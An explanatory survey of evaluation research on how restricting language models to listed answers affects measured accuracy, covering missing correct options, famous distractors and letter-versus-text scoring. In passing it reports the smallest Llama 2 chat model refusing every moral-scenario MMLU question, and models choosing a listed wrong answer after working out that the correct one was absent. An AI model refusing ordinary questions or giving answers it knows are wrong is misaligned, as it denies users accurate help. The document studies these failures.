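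Asking for a format may reduce accuracy more than blocking does. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that, of the answers models got right when writing freely, 24.1% became wrong when the prompt asked for a structured format, and 25.9% became wrong when software also enforced the format by blocking. Overall accuracy was 61.5% for free answers, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with both. These formats applied to a whole response, so a request to pick one country might reduce accuracy less.

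### Several spellings of one answer

A candidate set usually contains one wording of each answer, but a model may split its probability among several. Suppose it assigns 0.12 to "United States", 0.15 to "USA", 0.08 to "America" and 0.20 to "Canada". The three names for the United States total 0.35, which makes it more probable than Canada. But if only "United States" and "Canada" are allowed, the formula gives Canada 63%.

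Researchers call this surface form competition. Nobody can list every synonym in advance, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found a simple way to rule out the problem in some cases. Different spellings can't change the winner if

1 − total probability of the options < probability of the first option − probability of the second

In their example, the question is what someone should use to submerge themselves in water. "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45. The test is cautious because it treats all the probability outside the allowed set as if it could belong to synonyms. In the example with Canada removed, 0.72 lies outside the allowed set and the gap between the first two options is 0.15, so the test can't rule out a change, even though most of the 0.72 belongs to Canada,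 which is not another name for France.

In 2023, researchers widely assumed that models would be more accurate if they put more probability on the answer options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this on six models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Listing lettered options and giving one worked example brought the total probability on the options close to 100% for every model. The instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 became more accurate as this total rose. Two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when it was lowest.

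A list of options can move all the probability onto those options and still leave a wrong one as the most probable. Today's assistants more closely resemble the instruction-tuned models, so a list is more likely to help them, but a high total probability on the options doesn't prove that the model's answer is right.

Another remedy corrects for options that are common in any text:

score = probability of the option after the question ÷ probability of the option without the question

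Unlike restriction, this can change the ranking of the options. It always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but it generally made the strongest models less accurate.

Overlapping options cause a related problem. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, examined a test that restricts models to the answers in its own data. Its possible birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, but it accepts only one of them for each person. Twelve of its 30 kinds of fact had such overlaps. The test also joins ready-made sentences to fixed answers, which produces awkward phrases such as "died at Edinburgh". A model may give such an answer a low score even if it has memorised the fact.

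Restricting the allowed answers didn't make LLaMA 65B's answers stable. When Hagström and colleagues compared pairs of wordings of the same question, the model chose the same answer 71% of the time. It picked the right answer under every wording for only 43% of the subjects.

### Keeping a model to the right type of answer

A model may fail a memory test because it gives the wrong kind of answer. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) reports this for mBERT, an early model that fills in missing words and was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Given a sentence like "X was born in ___", mBERT filled the gap with years, but the correct answers were cities.

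They therefore used typed querying, which collects all the right answers in the data for each kind of fact and picks the one that mBERT scores highest. mBERT had no information about this candidate set. Across 53 languages, its average accuracy on answers longer than one token rose from 3% to 17%.

Better wording helped much less. Native speakers corrected the machine-translated German sentences and rephrased them to ask for the right type of answer. Without a candidate set, accuracy rose only from 18.1% to 20.9% in German and from 0.4% to 0.7% in Japanese.

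Typed querying measures what a model has memorised more fairly, but it also makes guessing easier. If the allowed answers are five continents, a random choice is right 20% of the time. Typed querying also doesn't remove a model's preference for particular answers of the right type. When asked where something was created, mBERT most often chose Italy in Italian, Germany in German and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the facts were the same. Taking the answer mBERT gave in most languages raised accuracy from 35.0% in English alone to 41.1%.

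The scoring rule can also change the prediction. Kassner and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of an answer's tokens so that long names would not score lower merely for being long. In the earlier country example, a similar average gives "United Kingdom" √(0.30 × 0.1) = 0.17 and "France" 0.10. The prediction would be "United Kingdom", as with token blocking, though for a different reason.

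### A choice between two authors

Restricting a model to two candidate answers can suggest knowledge that never appears in its written answers. Nine of the smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested never wrote a book's real author, even when the prompt contained no false statement. The researchers also compared the probabilities that all 31 models assigned to the true author and to a wrong author not named in the prompt. Every model gave the true author the higher probability at least half the time, and the same was true for the other five kinds of fact.

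Both results can be true because the comparison depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, however small they are. If the true author has a probability of 0.002% and the wrong one 0.001%, the formula gives the true author 67%.

Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that what the models have stored favours the right answer. When the small models are asked about book authors, being right "at least half" the time is very weak evidence for this, because random guessing would also be right about half the time. With 500 books, about 19 in 20 scores from guessing would fall between 46% and 54%, so a model needs to score above 54% to provide much evidence.

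None of the nine models scored below 50%, which is some evidence that they weren't only guessing, since about half would then be expected to. But they all answered the same questions with the same pairs of names, so these are not nine independent tests. A model might also prefer the true author just because that name is more common. Comparing its preference between the same two names with and without the book's title would show whether the title makes any difference.

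When the prompt contained a false statement, the two scoring methods agreed closely on how often models gave the memory answer (a correlation of about 0.98), but less closely on how often they gave the context answer (about 0.73). Models sometimes wrote a third answer, which a choice between two candidates can't record.

### When the letter and the written answer disagree

Many multiple-choice tests compare only the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply. This works well if the model is about to write a letter, but a chat model may be about to write "Sure" instead. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with a probability of 0.90, "C" with 0.03 and "A" with 0.01. The formula then gives C 75% of the probability on those two letters, even though the full reply might be "Sure! The answer is A."

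Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens in six chat models. They compared the most likely option letter at the first token with the option given in the model's full reply, which they identified with a trained classifier. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two answers differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model. The table shows the results for four of the models on MMLU.

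| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Refusals were another cause. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on that subject. Letter scoring still produced an answer to each question, because it can't record a refusal unless refusing is one of the options.

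Examples in the prompt could also affect the letter a model rated most likely more than the answer it wrote. One version of the survey prompt showed the expected format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, the largest Llama 2 model rated C the most likely letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when it was instructed to start with a single letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written answers changed less than the letters in five of the six models.

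These models are old, and the gap was already much smaller in the larger ones. Reasoning creates a newer version of the problem, because a letter read at the start of the reply comes before any reasoning. Software can let the model reason freely and restrict only its final answer. In Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at sorting questions by type rose from 41.6% with restriction alone to 63.1% with this method. But gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same test fell from 72.9% to 60.4%, possibly because a 300-token limit cut its reasoning short.

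## What does a model do when the list lacks the right answer or is full of famous wrong ones?

Suppose a prompt asks for Céline Dion's nationality and lists only Switzerland, France and Belgium. A model that has memorised the answer "Canada" can choose one of the wrong countries, abstain by replying that none of them is right, or answer "Canada" anyway.

As with contradicting texts, a model must know the right answer for a wrong choice to be evidence that it followed the options rather than its memory. Careful tests therefore first check that the model picks the right option from a complete list, then delete that option.

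### Two wrong sums

In an early test of this kind, *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple additions, each with two wrong sums as options and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". They counted a reply as a success if it rejected both options or gave the right sum, so the score combines abstentions with off-list answers.

The table shows the success rates with no further hint, with a warning that the answer may be missing, and with an instruction to choose exactly one option. The last column gives the accuracy when one of the two options was right.

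| Model | No hint | Warning | Order to choose | Right sum listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.5% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.5% | 100% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, base | 99% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B, post-trained | 16% | 53% | 16% | 89.1% |

A low score on these tests partly reflects how closely a model follows instructions. After one sentence of warning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every list that lacked the right answer, so it could tell when the answer was missing. Without the warning, it followed the instruction to reply with a letter. In another series of prompts, removing the instruction "Respond solely with A or B" raised the success rate from 9% to 84%. When asked to reason first, Claude 3 Haiku worked out that 59 + 63 is 122 and then answered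 "B. 123".

Post-training made Qwen2-Math much more likely to choose an answer from a bad list, but it doesn't always have this effect. DeepSeekMath 7B succeeded on 92% of questions as a base model, 12% after instruction training and 100% after further training on human preferences.

People make the same mistake. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers a quiz of 30 sums, three of which had no right option, and let them type any reply in a text field. Fourteen volunteers did not notice any of the three.

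### Questions the models had already solved

The models in that test are all from 2024 or earlier, and the instructions gave them no permitted way to abstain. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, October 2026) reported results for newer models that were allowed to abstain. Kim and Jung took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the right option. In the prompt, they told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no option was correct and stated a scoring rule of four points for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining.

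Kim and Jung had already removed questions where another right answer might remain, such as one that asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and included both the simplified ratio and 15:60 among its options. For each model, they then looked at the questions it had answered correctly in all three runs with the complete list.

GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. With the complete list, their accuracy was 98.3% and 96.7%. Both models have successors, and GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort, so today's best models may do better.

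Two of GPT-5-mini's replies show how this happens. In one, the model correctly calculated that an infinite series adds up to about 1.582, then chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it worked out that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not among the options. It then chose 6, the answer to a better-known problem of the same type, reasoning that this must be the intended answer. The prompt had said what to do if no option was correct, so the model had no need to guess what was intended, though such a guess might be sensible in a real exam with a misprint.

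GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in 42.2% of the general-knowledge questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% of the mathematics questions. Kim and Jung caution against comparing these figures directly, because the general-knowledge questions had three options left and the mathematics questions had nine. The gap may also exist because a nearly right answer is easier to defend in history or law than in arithmetic. The general-knowledge result is more relevant to a question about nationality, because a model has to remember that fact and can't calculate it.

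### What the instruction says about abstaining

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The table gives the share of wrong choices on reliably solved mathematics questions under three versions of the prompt, all with the same scoring rule.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
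| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling a model to abstain when unsure helped little and sometimes made things worse. This makes sense if the model has worked out the answer but the list lacks it, because the model then has no reason to be unsure about the question. Only the last version of the prompt mentions that the right answer may be missing from the list.

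The size of the penalty hardly mattered. If an option has a probability p of being right, choosing it has an expected score of

4p − 1 × (1 − p)

which is above zero when p is more than 20%. With a penalty of half a point, the threshold falls to 11%, and with a penalty of two points it rises to 33%. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option about 13% of the time under all three penalties. If these choices were calculated bets, they should have become rarer as the penalty increased, unless the model was nearly always more than 33% confident.

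Written reasoning helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option in 69.5% of reliably solved cases when it had to answer at once, and in 13.6% when it could write out its reasoning first. GPT-5-mini, which reasons internally before it replies, did about equally well under both instructions.

### How often models answer off the list

These models almost never gave the missing answer as their final reply. Kim and Jung counted every completed reply that contained neither a listed letter nor "ABSTAIN". This gives an upper limit on off-list answers of 0.06% of questions for GPT-5 and 2.03% for Claude Sonnet 5. A model may well write the right number in its reasoning and still give the letter of a wrong one as its final answer.

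Models also give off-list answers in classification, where the right label is normally on the list. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned models to label messages by topic. Its 8-billion-parameter model gave a label from outside the fixed set in 100 of 39,172 cases (0.26%). Most of the invented labels were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue".

Models without such training leave the list more often. The off-list answers in *Zero-MELO* (0.8 to 7.9%) include labels such as "Touching forehead" and "Adjusting tie", which describe gestures but do not match the supplied names. In *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026), all four open models asked to sort lines of medical notes into a given set of sections invented section names, although Llama 3.3 70B invented only four. Very small models can be far worse. Most of Qwen3-1.7B's free answers in Xu and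 Bouyarmane's tests matched no option.

These invented labels look like variations on the list, with little sign that the model is answering with a memorised fact. None of these studies covers recommendation, where a model picks films or products from a list of candidates. The model can have memorised many of the names on such a list, as well as similar names that aren't on it, so the rates could be quite different.

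### Answers pooled from several questions

A model can reach the right option by eliminating the others, without recognising the answer itself. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) devised answer pooling to make this harder. They took five questions about the same passage, each with four options, and put all 20 options into one list. The model had to match each question to its answer and could use each option only once. Pooling reduces the chance of guessing all five correctly from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

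All 18 models that Eltahir and colleagues tested did worse when the options for different questions were pooled into one list than when each question had its own. On one set of long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. To test whether the longer list caused the drop, they replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages. The five models they ran on their own computers averaged 75.8% with separate lists, 59.6% with the ordinary pool and 84.2% with these unrelated options. The plausible wrong options therefore caused the drop.

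They then deleted two of the five right answers. The table shows how often models answered the affected questions anyway. In the first two columns, the instructions allowed the reply "none". In the third, "none of these" was one of the printed options.

| Model | Pooled list | Separate lists | Separate lists with "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
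| Gemma 4 26B | 67.7% | 49.7% | 33.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% |

Seven of the eight open models answered at least 87% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled version. Printing "none of these" as an option helped every model, but it also made ten of the eleven text models reject more questions whose answer was present. Qwen3-32B never rejected such questions with the pooled list, but rejected 10.9% of them with the printed option.

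The models had to answer with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which probably raised these rates. The answers were in the passage, so the test mostly measures how well a model notices a missing answer, rather than its memory. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse on questions that need expert knowledge, answering 38% of the unanswerable questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

### Plausible and unrelated options

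Some older models picked an answer even when every option was obviously wrong, as "bus", "peach" and "scooter" would be for Dion's nationality. When Góral and colleagues offered random nouns as answers to sums, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math always refused.

In October 2026, Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models (Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions), which return a probability for each listed choice and write no text. Munot removed every right choice from lists of passages or software tools and added "none of the above". When the remaining choices came at random from elsewhere in the data, the models selected "none of the above" in 93 to 100% of cases.

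The models did worse with the plausible wrong choices written for each question. In HotpotQA, where the task is to find passages that support an answer, the rate fell from 100% with random passages to between 79% and 88%. In European Court of Human Rights cases where the court had found no violation, the models selected "none of the above" only 7% to 37% of the time. The HotpotQA comparison is cleaner because the court cases had no version with random choices, and judging whether a state violated someone's rights is difficult even with a good list.

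When the list had no "none of the above" option, Jev and Liquid d1 always chose something, and their average probability for the chosen item was between 0.49 and 0.87. These probabilities are weak evidence of whether the choice is right, as with any restricted set of options. GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes refused, returning no answer for 14,420 of 31,435 lists of random choices but for far fewer of the other lists.

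"Switzerland, France, Belgium" is a plausible list for a French-speaking singer, so it is more like the difficult lists than the easy ones. Going by this evidence, a model would be less likely to reject it than a list of fruit and vehicles.

### Famous wrong answers

A model may also choose a wrong option because it is famous. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this with a benchmark called PopMCQ. They took 12,210 factual questions, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and measured the fame of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They then made six four-option versions of each question. The table shows the average accuracy of 22 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, before and after a correction for fame.

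| Design | Wrong options | Accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Gradient | Three of decreasing fame, all more famous than the answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | One very famous, two of medium fame | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| Reverse control | Three less famous than the answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
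| None of the above | One very famous, two obscure; "none of the above" is right | 14.5% | 25.9% |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically prefer famous wrong answers. One of their main arguments is that, on questions models could answer without options, 99.8% of the wrong answers chosen in the popular trap were more famous than the right answer. But every wrong option in that design is more famous than the right answer, so random guessing would produce the same result.

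The same problem affects Abdallah and colleagues' correlation between being right and the fame of the chosen option, which averages −0.88 in the popular trap. The right answer there is always the least famous option, so the correlation is bound to be negative whatever the model prefers. Among the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rises from 37% to 58% with size while the correlation stays between −0.90 and −0.85. Abdallah and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are no less biased, but the correlation would also stay about the same if the design largely determined it. The design also explains why the correlation turns positive in the reverse control.

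Changes in accuracy are better evidence, and they are small for the open models. Average accuracy was slightly higher in the popular trap than with random wrong options. On one of the four sets of questions, Llama 3 8B went from 44.9% to 45.5% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 31.2% to 31.1%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a globally famous answer may be easier to rule out because it is less related to the question. The direct contest lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on average, and by 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B on that set.

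The reverse control is less informative than it seems because the researchers probably reused the baseline options for many questions. They did so whenever a question lacked three wrong answers more obscure than the right one, and most of the right answers are already obscure.

Commercial models showed a clearer effect on 874 of the questions. The popular trap lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 70.1% to 64.5% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. These drops are the study's best evidence that famous options can draw a model away from the right one.

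However, another figure that Abdallah and colleagues report for these models cannot be right as defined. It measures how often a model picks one of the two most famous options, both of which are wrong in the popular trap. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet that share is 50.5%, which adds up to 109% with its 58.7% of right answers. The totals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini are also above 100%. The mistake may lie only in this second measure, but it is a reason to repeat the accuracy tests.

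### Avoiding "none of the above"

In the last design, "none of the above" was always the right answer, but the open models chose it 11% of the time, according to the study's chart. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The models chose the most famous option 34% of the time.

The famous option had only a modest lead over each obscure one, since the two obscure options received the remaining 55% of choices, or about 27.5% each. The pull towards fame is therefore weaker than that comparison suggests. The main effect is that models avoid "none of the above", whatever the alternatives are.

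Models also differ widely. On the same set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 3.2% correctly and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%. The researchers took the letter with the highest probability as each model's answer, so the models had no chance to reason. Munot's decision models, which are newer, selected "none of the above" far more often when the other choices were unrelated.

### Correcting for fame

The correction, called PopDebias, reduces the probability of each option according to its fame:

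new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − b × fame of the option ÷ fame of the most famous option)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The number b sets the strength of the correction, and a small formula estimates it for each question. The table follows an example from Abdallah and colleagues in which b is 0.732 and C is the right answer. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together without changing their order.

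| Option | Fame | Old probability | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the popular trap, where the right answer is always the least famous option. This gain is weak evidence of the method's value, because someone who knew nothing about the subject could score 100% by always choosing the most obscure name. The method similarly favours "None of the above", which counts as having no fame.

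PopDebias is more flexible than that simple rule. It gained 2.5 points in the reverse control, where the simple rule would fail completely. But PopDebias fits its formula for b on questions with known answers, usually a tenth of the data. If those questions were built the same way as the test questions, the formula can reflect whether famous options tend to be wrong in the test.

The gain of 7.2 points with random wrong options is more relevant to ordinary use. Even this figure may overstate the gain there, because the right answers in PopMCQ are mostly obscure. A fairer test would fit the formula on PopMCQ and apply it to exams written by people who paid no attention to how famous the options were.

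### When a model can write the answer but doesn't choose it

Abdallah and colleagues asked five open models questions without any options. They then gave each model the questions it had answered correctly again, this time as popular traps, with the right answer listed among famous wrong ones. The models chose the answer they had earlier given from memory only about half the time, from 33.5% for Gemma 2 9B to 65% for Phi-4.

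The fame of the wrong options may not explain the low scores, because the paper doesn't report how the models did on the same questions with random wrong options. Gemma 2 9B scored 33.6% on the whole set and did no better on the questions it could answer without options, which suggests that it had trouble with lettered options in general.

Whatever the cause, these models failed to give answers they could remember when they had to choose from a list. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did something similar when the right option was missing, even when they were allowed to abstain. In these tests, the options often overrode an answer the model could already give, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that a model's memory overrides the options.
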